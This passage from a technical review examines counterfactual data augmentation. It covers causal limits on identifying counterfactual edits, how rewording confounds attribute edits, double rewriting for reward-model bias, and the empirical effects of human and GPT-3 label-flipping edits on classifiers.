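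Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, calculate how much remains open when a cause and its effect each have two values. Fawkes and Evans's formula for groups with equal rates is a special case. Let q₀ and q₁ be the shares of reviews without a joke for faulty and good products, and let λ be the unknown share of people who never joke. Then

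```
share of reviews that would gain or lose a joke = q₀ + q₁ − 2λ,
where max(0, q₀ + q₁ − 1) ≤ λ ≤ min(q₀, q₁)
```

If 80% of reviews of faulty products and 60% of reviews of good ones have no joke, the share of reviews that would gain or lose a joke if the product's quality changed could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A separate dataset that shows the effect of another cause of joking can narrow this range, even if no dataset records product quality, joking and the other cause together.

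*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) states the problem for machine-learning systems that predict the consequences of actions, such as where a boat will end up if it takes a certain heading while an unseen current pushes it. Its Proposition 2.1 says that two structural models can agree on the distribution of outcomes under every action and still predict different alternatives for the same observed event. In the example, U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1:

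```
outcome under action a:    Y(a)  = U
outcome under action a′:   Y(a′) = U        (model 1)
                           Y(a′) = 1 − U    (model 2)
```

Both models produce numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 under either action. If action a gave 0.9, a′ would have given 0.9 in model 1 and 0.1 in model 2. These distributions don't determine which outcome under one action corresponds to which outcome under the other.

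Using a more powerful model does not establish how outcomes under different actions match up for the same individual. Some generative models can infer the random noise behind an observed outcome and reuse it under another action, which looks like the abduction step. But *Counterfactual World Models* proves that one could relabel the noise separately for each action, for instance by swapping u and 1 − u under a′ alone, and change the counterfactuals without changing any prediction that data could test. By the same reasoning, perfectly imitating satisfied and dissatisfied reviewers would not be enough for a language model to produce the complaint that a particular satisfied reviewer would have written. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) finds a similar limit in causal models. If there are no hidden common causes, the causal graph and observational data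 together determine the result of every intervention, but counterfactuals still require the matching.

How much it matters that an edited text is a true counterfactual depends on how a developer uses the pairs. Ordinary augmentation averages the loss over single texts with their labels, so it needs the right distribution of edited texts for each label, but not the right original for each edited text. A penalty on the difference between paired outputs does depend on the matching, as does any test that counts output changes within pairs. For example, a model that responded only to jokes would be invariant to product quality if joking were a writer's habit. If joking depended on the product as described, the same model would change its output on every true pair.

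### What further assumptions can supply

The assumption that Feder and colleagues make about patients with matching records M is part of a condition called strong ignorability, which also requires each caregiver to treat some patients with each kind of record. The distribution of notes that caregiver c would have written for all patients is then

```
P( X(c) ) = Σ_m  P( X | C = c, M = m ) · P( M = m )
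```

In practice, a developer sorts patients by their records, takes the notes that c really wrote for each kind of patient, and combines them in the proportions of the whole hospital. Feder and colleagues point out that a developer can also use a two-sample statistical test to compare edited notes with real ones by c about similar patients. This checks the distribution, which is what ordinary augmentation needs, but does not show what c would have written about one particular patient.

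To get individual notes, they add a constant-effect assumption: moving to caregiver c shifts the vector that represents a note by the same amount for all patients with matching records. *Counterfactual World Models* uses a similar rule for physical systems:

```
counterfactual outcome = observed outcome
                       + predicted outcome under a′
                       − predicted outcome under a
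```

If a uniform current pushes the boat ten metres east on any heading, the rule infers the push from the observed outcome and applies it to the new heading. In four simulated environments, the rule explained 86–96% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes, compared with 38–46% for the same predictive models without it. The rule fails when the hidden factor changes the size of the action's effect, as when a worn motor delivers only a fraction of each command. When Y(a′) = 1 − U, its mean squared error is four times that of ignoring the observed outcome and predicting the average. Data without matched outcomes cannot confirm that the effect is constant.

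Mohebbi, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Residual Data Augmentation for Regression*, apply the idea to tabular data. For example, if a bidding war pushed a house's price above the model's prediction, they change a minor feature such as the garage finish, recompute the prediction and add the same surplus. This is valid only if the surplus is independent of the edited feature, given the features they leave unchanged. A hidden common cause of the feature and the price would break that independence. They therefore exclude features that appear related to the surplus, and they discard the augmented data unless it significantly improves predictions on held-out examples. The held-out test would be just as easy to apply to text, provided the held-out examples do not contain the shortcut.

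Constant effects are less plausible for writing than for boats. In the toy model of straightforward and sarcastic reviewers, disliking a product moves the two groups' tone in opposite directions.

An edited text is known to match the true counterfactual when the developer's own program creates the attribute. If a script appends "I think the answer is B" to a question, deleting that sentence recovers exactly the prompt that would have existed without it. Many of the pairs used in alignment are made this way. They are true counterfactuals for the presence of a sentence, but not necessarily for a user's belief, since someone who really thought the answer was B might have asked the question differently.

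### Every edit also changes the wording

An editor has to change words to change a patient's gender in a prompt, and language models react to changes in wording even when the meaning stays the same. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls such an edit a compound treatment because it combines the attribute with the particular words that express it. In causal inference, the effect of a treatment is well defined only if different versions of the treatment have the same effect. Writing "female patient" and swapping the pronouns are two versions of the same change, and a model may respond to them differently.

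One test used 919 medical questions for which the patient's gender was irrelevant. Swapping the gendered words changed the answer of a model with 8 billion parameters in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence, which altered about the same share of the text, changed it in 14.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, and this difference was statistically significant. It matters that the two edits alter similar amounts of text, because a larger paraphrase can change more answers. In another test, as paraphrases went from altering 5% of a prompt to 60%, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on one question.

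Yang and colleagues then re-examined a published study of medical triage that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style. They tested two models on 100 patient descriptions, using four kinds of edit, three questions and five measures, which gave 120 comparisons between edits and paraphrases. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five involved the smaller model and an edit that added exclamations and words like "really", and none involved gender. Comparing the edits only with repeated runs of the same question would not have been enough, because 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model produced more change than repetition did, but 12 of those 14 did not produce significantly more change than a paraphrase.

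These null results are weaker than they may look. A hundred descriptions are too few to reveal small effects, and a paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning can change answers itself, so the gender edit needs a larger effect to stand out. The measures also record how much an answer changes but not in which direction. If rewording moved answers at random while changing the gender always moved them slightly against women, the two edits could flip similar numbers of answers, although only the gender effect would be discriminatory.

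Yang and colleagues found this kind of directional bias in another task, in which models read 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and named each person's occupation. Making the subject female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by roughly 40%. The shift was far larger than chance could explain, but it rarely changed the answer because the models were usually very confident. For the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. Comparing edits with a paraphrase baseline can therefore still reveal a real bias, but counting flipped answers can miss one that a signed measure detects.

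Pairs built from templates can exaggerate effects in another way. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how far apart demographic groups lie in language models' internal representations. Replacing template sentences with natural paraphrases reduced the separation by gender from 8.3 to 2.8 in one model and the separation by age from 18.8 to 7.6 in another, though the groups were still almost perfectly distinguishable. Most of the paraphrases dropped the demographic word and were discarded, which left 208 usable pairs.

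An edit that swaps gender also changes the wording, which makes the effect of training on such edits hard to interpret. A developer who saw only the 14.9% figure might train the smaller model on gender-swapped pairs, and the number of flipped answers might well fall. But the model could have become less sensitive to wording in general, or merely used to the swapped words. Training a second model on the same number of paraphrase pairs would help to distinguish these explanations from reduced sensitivity to gender.

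A label-preserving pair also teaches the model to ignore everything that differs between its two texts. If the rewriter removes hedges whenever it changes the patient's gender, the model learns to ignore hedges. In their 2021 survey, Feder and colleagues warn that edits can create new shortcuts too. Annotators who must rewrite a contradiction without using "not" may all choose the same substitute, which then predicts the label just as "not" did. A developer can reduce both problems by expressing the attribute in many ways, so that the incidental changes vary between pairs while the intended change stays the same.

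### Guessing why someone wrote a text

An editor must infer why a text reads as it does to judge how it would have read under different conditions. Mouli and colleagues study human and automated editors that choose the most likely explanation, and call such an editor a context-guessing machine.

In one toy model, the task is to predict whether a review is helpful, regardless of its author's sentiment. A positive review may come from a sincere reviewer or a sarcastic one, so its complete set of counterfactuals contains a negative and a neutral version, both with the original label. An editor who always assumes sincerity writes only the negative version. A classifier trained on these edits learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but may still treat neutral ones differently.

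The guess is right nine times out of ten, and the resulting error is hard to notice because each edited review is plausible. In this example, the gap would close if the training data contained neutral reviews and the editor recognised their writers as sarcastic, since the edited copies of those reviews would be positive. Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing never imposes more invariance than the full set of counterfactuals, and they show that the failure is possible in general by giving a case in which guessing imposes less.

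The proposed remedy is to consider several explanations for a text instead of choosing one. The editor can draw explanations at random in proportion to their probability, or work through all the likely ones, and human annotators can be given a suggested context with each text. This requires some estimate of how likely each explanation is. The same problem arises when rewriting answers for reward models. A long answer may be long because its author knew a lot or because they padded it, and shortening it should remove facts in the first case and repetition in the second. An instruction to "make this shorter and change nothing else" doesn't specify which to remove, so the rewriter has to guess.

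### Learning to edit from confounded data

Many developers train or prompt a generative model to make the edits, but that model may have learned the correlation they want to remove, as in the earlier example of invented blood-pressure readings. *DoubleGen* (2025) corrects a generator for such differences between groups, for example treated and untreated patients, assuming that the data include every common cause of treatment and outcome.

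Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, ask which edits remove a correlation caused by confounding. Their main examples are images of handwritten digits in which the colour closely tracks the digit. They prove that changing either the digit or the colour independently of the other removes the correlation. Pasting random patches from one image into another, a standard form of augmentation, doesn't remove it, because each patch keeps its original combination of shape and colour.

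They trained classifiers on several kinds of augmented data and tested them on images without the correlation.

| Training data | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 69.8% | 50.1% | 41.8% |
| Extra copies of the exceptions | 75.4% | 57.4% | 45.5% |
| Patches pasted between images | 43.7% | 32.0% | 16.6% |
| Digit changed by an adversarial network | 61.3% | 41.0% | 17.5% |
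| Digit changed by a diffusion model | 80.3% | 73.8% | 62.7% |

The last two rows use the same causal recipe with different image generators. The diffusion model improved accuracy by 11 to 24 percentage points. With the adversarial network, accuracy was worse than with no augmentation, so a correct causal graph did not make up for poor edits.

Reddy and colleagues trained these generators on the exceptions, the few images in which a digit did not have its usual colour, because a generator needs such images to learn to change one without the other. A learned editor can therefore depend on exceptions just as reweighting does. If every user in a dataset is right, the dataset contains no example of a correct solution alongside a mistaken user. A hand-written rule that inserts the mistaken opinion avoids this problem, and a language model trained on broader data may avoid it too.

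Two studies of chest X-rays suggest that a flawed image editor can still be useful. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) acknowledges that real data probably violate the assumptions behind its counterfactuals. The researchers made the angle of the X-ray a misleading clue to fluid around the lungs. Under the strongest bias, changing the angle altered the diagnosis in 59.3% of cases without augmentation and in 11.5% with it. This test also used generated images, so some of the improvement could come from the model having trained on images in the generator's style. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), the researchers trained generators on data with a planted link between sex and the same condition. The generated images still improved the diagnostic model at every level of bias they tried.

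### Rewriting twice

A language model that rewrites a text tends to leave its own traces, such as corrected spelling and tidier formatting. Comparing an original with its rewrite then measures the attribute and the traces together. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, remove the traces from the comparison by rewriting each text twice. Their aim is to measure how much an attribute W, such as length or positive sentiment, affects the score R that a reward model gives an answer. For an answer that has the attribute, the two possible comparisons are

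```
one rewrite:   R(original) − R(rewrite without W)
two rewrites:  R(rewrite of the rewrite, with W restored) − R(rewrite without W)
```

In one example, W is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. The researchers added typing errors to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the errors without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. A single rewrite therefore makes an initial vowel appear to lower the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, as the researchers added more errors, the bias in the single-rewrite estimate grew, but the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

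Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average effect under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's accidental changes must follow the same distribution whichever way it changes the attribute. Second, the effect of those changes on the score must add to the effect of everything else, without interacting with it. A rewriter that corrects spelling in both directions satisfies the first assumption. One that invents facts when it lengthens an answer, but deletes only repetition when it shortens one, violates it.

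For real reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short answers gave a much larger estimate of the preference for length than the two-rewrite correction did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the models' reported "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also note that no ground truth exists for the quality of a rewrite, so someone still has to read and judge the rewrites.

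Rewriting twice corrects an average but leaves the individual pairs as imperfect as before. For training, each pair could be built from two rewritten texts, so that both carry the rewriter's traces and the traces do not reveal which value of the attribute is the edited one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* addresses the related problem of attributes that change together in rewritten answers by adding pairs labelled as ties.

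### What damaged edits teach a model

Suppose the edits in the worked example of a model that grades mathematics solutions also alter a core feature, the soundness of the working. As before, soundness matches the true grade 80% of the time, and the user's opinion matches it 90% of the time. Each of the 1,000 solutions appears once as collected and once with the user's opinion reversed. The rewriter now also damages 30% of the edited copies, making sound working look unsound or unsound working look sound, while these copies keep their original labels.

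The working now looks sound in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of edited copies of correct solutions, instead of 80%, and in 38% of edited copies of incorrect solutions, instead of 20%. The rates for the originals are still 80% and 20%. Of the 500 correct solutions in the augmented data that the user calls "correct", 450 are originals and 50 are edited copies, so 450 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.62 = 391 have sound-looking working. Of the 500 incorrect solutions that the user calls "correct", 50 are originals and 450 are edited copies, so 50 × 0.2 + 450 × 0.38 = 181 have sound-looking working.

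| Working looks sound | User says "correct" | Perfect edits: correct / incorrect | Damaged edits: correct / incorrect | Chance of being correct, damaged edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 400 / 100 | 391 / 181 | 68.4% |
| yes | no | 400 / 100 | 319 / 109 | 74.5% |
| no | yes | 100 / 400 | 109 / 319 | 25.5% |
| no | no | 100 / 400 | 181 / 391 | 31.6% |

The user's opinion makes no difference when the edits are perfect, but when they are damaged, a solution is less likely to be correct if the user says it is, whatever the working looks like. The best predictor for these data therefore treats the user's approval as evidence against the solution, because the opinion now helps to identify edited copies. When the user calls an incorrect solution correct, the text is usually an edited copy, and its working looks sound more often than it should. Sound working is therefore weaker evidence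 of a correct solution when the user approves of it.

Augmentation would have made a model that trusted the user too much distrust the user without good reason. A grader that only had to answer "correct" or "incorrect" would still follow the working in every row and score 80%, but the distrust would do harm where the probabilities themselves are used, as when a reward model's scores rank answers. On data like the original, a model that reported the probabilities in the table would rank a random correct solution above a random incorrect one 67% of the time, counting ties as half. If the correlation reversed, so that users were right 10% of the time, the figure would be 93%. With perfect edits, it would be 80% in both settings.

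A check on the overall mix of texts would barely detect the damage. Among texts in which the user says "correct", the share with working that looks sound rises from 50% to 57%, so the distance between text distributions in the earlier error bound is only about 0.07. Reading individual pairs reveals more. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators examined a language model's edits, which were meant to introduce reasoning flaws into scientific papers. They judged that 90.2% of the edits had the intended effect but only 79.4% were minimal.

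One repair applies the idea behind rewriting twice. The developer discards the originals and has the rewriter produce both versions of every solution. If the rewriter damages both versions at the same 30% rate, a solution with sound-looking working is correct 62% of the time, whatever the user says. The model then no longer uses the user's opinion, but it gives the working less weight than it should.

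Another repair is to find and remove the damaged copies, but removing only the copies brings back the original shortcut, because the data would again contain more texts in which the user is right than wrong. A solution with sound working would be correct 84% of the time when the user agrees with it and 75% when the user disagrees. Removing each damaged copy together with its original restores the 80% in both cases if all kinds of solution are equally likely to be damaged, but it discards 300 of the 1,000 pairs.

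## Edits that flip the label, and the features they leave unedited

A faithful edit with the right label can still mislead a model about the features the edit leaves unchanged. This is a problem of coverage, the fifth premise of the argument for augmentation. It is most serious for label-flipping pairs, in which the editor changes a text's meaning so that its correct label changes too. Developers of reward models make similar pairs when they improve or worsen an answer, but the research described here concerns film reviews, natural language inference and abusive posts.

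One advantage of label-flipping pairs over label-preserving ones is that the editor doesn't have to name the shortcut, only to know what determines the label. The editor leaves everything else the same, including shortcuts that nobody has noticed. If an editor turns an unfavourable review of a horror film into a favourable one, the word "horror" appears once with each label and no longer helps to predict either.

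### Three rules for editors

A widely used dataset of this kind comes from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton required their editors to make the text fit the new label, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. They hired the editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid $0.65 per revision. In pilot studies, a film review took about five minutes to revise.

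The film-review dataset has 2,440 reviews and one revised version of each, with the opposite sentiment. The natural language inference dataset has three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. For each of the two labels an original didn't have, editors changed the premise in one version and the hypothesis in another, making four edited versions per original. *PairCFR* (2024), which uses the same data, reports 2,266 originals and 9,064 edits.

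The editors reversed a review's sentiment in many ways. They turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic", put scare quotes around words of praise, and raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. Two people revised each review, and they overlapped on only about a quarter of the positions that either one changed. Each revision therefore left unedited many words that the other editor changed.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained classifiers on the original reviews, the revised reviews or both. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and a support vector machine, a simple classifier that here uses weighted word counts.

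| Training reviews | Word counts: original / revised test reviews | BERT: original / revised test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% / 51.0% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% / 91.2% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
| 1,707 of each | 83.7% / 87.3% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
| 3,414 original | 85.1% / 54.3% | 90.2% / 86.1% |

The word-count classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. It had associated words such as "romantic" and "especially" with favourable reviews, and "horror" and "script" with unfavourable ones. Editors had no reason to change these words when they revised a review to reverse its label, so the words had the opposite association in the revised reviews, and the two associations cancelled out in the combined data. Training on both kinds lowered accuracy on the original test reviews by less than two percentage points, compared with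 training on the same number of original reviews.

BERT could learn to tell original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, so some of the improvement on revised reviews may reflect the editors' habits. Tests on text from other sources avoid this problem. With equal amounts of training data, training on the combined set raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

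For natural language inference, the edits weakened a well-known shortcut, guessing the label from the hypothesis without reading the premise. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 original pairs and 44.0% after training on a mix of original and edited pairs of the same total size. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. With the same change in training data, BERT, which saw both sentences, improved from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with edited premises but fell from 77.8% to 73.5% on the original test set. Training BERT on 500,000 original pairs brought it to only 54.3% on the edited premises.

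### A linear model of the benefit

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a small causal model to explain these gains. A common cause z affects a core feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂, but only the core feature affects the label:

```
x₁ = b·z + u₁
x₂ = c·z + u₂
y  = a·x₁ + u_y
```

If a learner observes x₁ exactly, ordinary linear regression gives it the weight a and gives x₂ no weight, even though x₂ is correlated with the label. The result changes when the learner observes x₁ with measurement noise. If a, b and c are all 1, z and the u terms each have variance 1, and the measurement noise has variance s, then

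```
weight on the core feature     = 3 / (3 + 2s)
weight on the spurious feature = s / (3 + 2s)
```

With no noise, the weights are 1 and 0. When s is 3, both are one third. As the noise grows without limit, they approach 0 and one half. The spurious feature becomes useful because it carries information about z, and therefore about the part of x₁ that the noise hides.

The words of a review contain no measurement noise, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network trained on limited data represents the core features imperfectly, which has a similar effect. A model may therefore rely on a shortcut even where the core features would be enough to predict the label.

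An editor's work can be interpreted in two ways. If the text causes the label, the editor intervenes on the core feature and supplies one value of it for each label. If the label causes the text, the experimenter intervenes on the label, and the editor simulates the text that would have followed. Under both interpretations, the edit breaks the link between the spurious feature and the label, so the learner gives the spurious feature no weight, even if it observes the core feature with noise.

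One way to test the model is to replace words in the training data with random words. If the words that people edit correspond to the core feature, replacing them should make a classifier rely more on spurious features, and its accuracy should fall most on text from other sources. Replacing the words that people left alone should lower accuracy on that text less, and might even raise it. Kaushik and colleagues tried both replacements on the film reviews and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

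| Classifier | Words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Edited | −11 | −28.7 |
| Word counts | Unedited | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Edited | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | Unedited | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The pattern fits the prediction, and it did not appear when an algorithm chose the important words from a network's attention or gradients. In natural language inference, replacing the words people had marked as important also did far more damage than replacing the rest. That comparison is less fair because it included only examples with at least ten marked words, which often had more marked words than unmarked ones.

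The test supports the claim that edited words carry core features, but not the claim that unedited words carry only spurious ones. BERT lost 13.6 points on Yelp reviews when random words replaced the unedited ones, which suggests that some of the replaced words were useful on unfamiliar text too. However, random words may also disrupt training in other ways.

### What happens to core features that nobody edits

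In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He showed that an incomplete edit can keep a model from learning a core feature. In one of their examples, the premise describes a woman whose two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." Changing "eating" to "drinking" turns entailment into contradiction, and so would changing "two" to "three." A model trained on only the first edit can learn to rely only on the verb, since every other word occurs with both labels.

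They made the argument exact with another linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each text has core features x_r and spurious features x_s, which are lists of numbers whose averages depend on the label:

```
x_r = y·μ_r + noise
x_s = y·μ_s + noise
```

The vectors μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. Linear regression on the original texts gives the weights μ_r/3 and μ_s/3. These weights have the same length because the two kinds of feature have the same statistical relation to the label.

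A complete edit changes the label from y to −y and shifts the core features by −2y·μ_r, which moves their mean to that of the opposite class. The spurious features don't change, so in the edited copy they point towards the wrong label. Across originals and copies together, the spurious features have zero covariance with both the label and the core features. Regression therefore gives the core features weights of μ_r/2 and the spurious features weights of 0, the same result as training on the core features alone.

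If the editor changes only some of the core features, the others stay fixed while the label flips, just as the spurious features do, so regression gives them no weight either. By the same calculation, if an edit moves a feature a fraction t of the way from one class average to the other, the augmented data keep a fraction t of that feature's covariance with the label. Training on label-flipping pairs therefore separates edited features from unedited ones, and these match the core and spurious features only if the edits are complete and minimal.

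Incomplete edits can make a model worse than no edits. Joshi and He measure a model's error as the average squared difference between its predictions and the invariant model's, on test data in which the spurious features are pure noise. Training on the original texts alone gives an error of 1/6. Let p be the edited features' share of the core features' squared signal, which is the squared length of the edited part of μ_r. According to Joshi and He's Proposition 1, augmentation with incomplete edits gives a larger error whenever p is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

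The figure of 0.767 results from a slip in the proof, which treats the edited and unedited core features as uncorrelated in the test data. They are correlated, because both depend on the label. Restoring the missing term changes the error of the augmented model as follows:

```
published:  1/2 + p/(1 + p) − p
corrected:  (1 − p) / (2·(1 + p))
```

The corrected error exceeds 1/6 when p is below one half, so augmentation is worse than none if the edits cover less than half of the squared signal. The correction lowers this threshold from about three quarters, but the qualitative conclusion still holds. Classification accuracy in the same model gives the same threshold of one half, as the middle column below shows.

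| Training data | Spurious correlation holds | Spurious features are noise | Correlation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Edits cover all of the core signal | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Edits cover three quarters | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Edits cover half | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Edits cover a quarter | 69% | 69% | 69% |

The threshold depends on whether the spurious features' correlation with the label reverses or merely disappears at deployment. Edits that cover only a quarter of the signal beat the original data by 19 percentage points if the correlation reverses, but do worse by seven points if it disappears. A developer who expects the correlation to disappear therefore needs much better coverage than one who expects it to reverse.

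### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

To test whether real edits have this problem, Joshi and He sorted the natural language inference edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing single words, or changing a negation or a number. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and compared the result with the same model trained on 1,400 unedited examples. The table's columns show the type of edit in the test pairs.

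| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Numbers changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Models trained on word replacements or insertions did best on their own type of edit and worse than models trained on unedited data on the other types shown. Training on phrase replacements carried over better to other types, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the same edits. The largest loss was on negation, where training on insertions scored 55.0% and training on unedited data 69.3%. The negation test had only 80 examples, and the gap narrowed to 57.8% against 66.8% when the researchers repeated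 the comparison with other samples of training data.

The harm also depended on the share of edits in the training set. In a further experiment with 7,000 examples, 10% of which were edits, models trained with insertions scored 77.3% on the negation test, the same as models trained only on unedited data. Across all types of edit combined, every augmented model beat the baseline by one and a half to two points. The ordinary examples apparently taught the models the core features that the edits left out.

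Results were more favourable on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Edits made up about 7% of its training data, and training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit tested. But training on negation edits slightly lowered accuracy on word and phrase replacements.

Joshi and He also tested the models on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset drawn from a wider range of sources than SNLI, the image-caption dataset that supplied the originals. When they held the training set at 1,400 examples and added types of edit one at a time, accuracy rose. But beyond about 2,000 examples, unedited data did better than more edits collected by the same procedure, which suggests that the further edits mostly repeated the types already present. In a comparison of two pretrained models, edited data made little difference to BERT's accuracy (60.2% with edits,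 59.7% without) but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

The edits even strengthened one of the shortcuts they might have removed. In the original data, hypotheses that contain "not" or "no" are usually contradictions. After editing, an even larger share were, presumably because inserting a negation is an easy way to contradict a premise. On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% with unedited training data to 55.7% with edited data. In the linear model's terms, the editors changed a spurious feature along with the label, so the augmented data kept the correlation between them.

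### Edited examples against new ones

Edits take time that people could spend writing new examples, so a fair comparison holds the number of examples fixed. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) made this comparison in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited training examples from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, on five samples of 8,300 unedited examples, and on the 1,700 originals alone. They trained each version 20 times with varied settings.

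The edits improved accuracy on MNLI over the 1,700 originals alone, but gave no advantage over the same number of unedited examples. This result is consistent with the earlier gains on tweets and product reviews, because Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tested only their sentiment classifiers on outside sources. Edits may also change more of the relevant features in sentiment tasks than in inference tasks. A film review usually expresses its sentiment in several places, and an editor has to change most of them to reverse it, while a single changed word can turn entailment into contradiction.

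Huang and colleagues suggest that variety of language is a likely reason. The edited dataset contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an unedited dataset of the same size and 21,500 in the originals. A minimal edit repeats most of the original text, so it adds less new language than a fresh example. Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data if an edit takes a worker as long as a new example.

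They also tested the models on hypotheses with the phrase "and false is not true" added to the end, which leaves the meaning unchanged. The model trained on edits did worse than both of the others, including the one trained on far fewer examples and no edits. Huang and colleagues still recommend minimal edits for testing, where the aim is to reveal a specific failure and the loss of variety matters less.

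### When a core feature depends on its context

Editing a core feature can also teach a model to rely on it too much. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) studied classifiers that detect sexism and hate speech. An editor can often make a sexist post harmless by changing the gendered word. A model trained on the pair can then learn to treat that word as the difference between sexist and harmless posts, although many harmless posts mention women, and some of them report sexism.

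The researchers trained BERT on original posts alone or on a mix of original and edited posts. They tested it on tweets containing gendered or identity words and on HateCheck, a set of short test cases for hate speech detectors. The table shows how often the classifiers flagged harmless posts and missed harmful ones.

| Task and test set | Harmless posts flagged: original data / with edits | Harmful posts missed: original data / with edits |
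|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% / 37% | 64% / 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% / 49% | 57% / 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% / 43% | 44% / 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% / 8% | 35% / 13% |

In three of the four comparisons, training on edits made the classifier flag more harmless posts. It also missed fewer harmful ones, and a score combining both kinds of error improved every time. A moderator who looked only at that score would have adopted the edited data without noticing that more people would lose harmless posts about their own identity.

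The exception was hate speech on HateCheck, where both kinds of error fell. Among the cases that only the augmented model got right, Sen and colleagues found statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Most of the hate speech edits changed words expressing emotion or attitude, so they also taught the model how the rest of a sentence can change the meaning of an identity word. When the researchers separated the edits by type, models trained only on edits to gendered and identity words usually flagged more harmless posts than the other models did, especially on HateCheck. Mixing these edits equally with other kinds reduced this error for hate speech without lowering the overall score.

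From these pairs, a classifier learns the opposite of what it learns from the identity swaps of Garg and colleagues, which change the identity word but keep the label. A classifier trained on only one kind of pair can learn to treat the identity word as decisive or as irrelevant. Each is right for some posts, because the word's importance depends on the words around it.

### More varied and less minimal edits

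If narrow edits cause the failure, broader ones should reduce it. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) tried to make edits by the language model GPT-3 more varied by giving it words from other texts. For each review or sentence pair, a search program retrieves similar passages with a different label, and GPT-3 edits the original using words from them. On its own, GPT-3 tended to make simple edits such as negation. In natural language inference, it made 1,400 negation edits without the retrieved words and 691 with them.

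Dixit and colleagues added a small number of these edits to the full original datasets and trained DeBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The table compares CORE with human edits of the same film reviews. The outside tests use tweets, short sentences from film reviews, and Yelp reviews.

| Training data | Tweets | Film sentences | Yelp | Human-edited film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
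| With human edits | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| With GPT-3 edits, no retrieval | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| With CORE edits | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 86.4% |

Training on CORE's edits gave higher accuracy than training on human edits on all three outside sources, but lower accuracy on reviews that people had edited in the same way as the human training edits. The Yelp result is weaker evidence than the other two because the passages CORE could retrieve included Yelp reviews. Adding the same number of unedited Amazon film reviews lowered accuracy on all three outside sources, so new text alone does not explain the gains.

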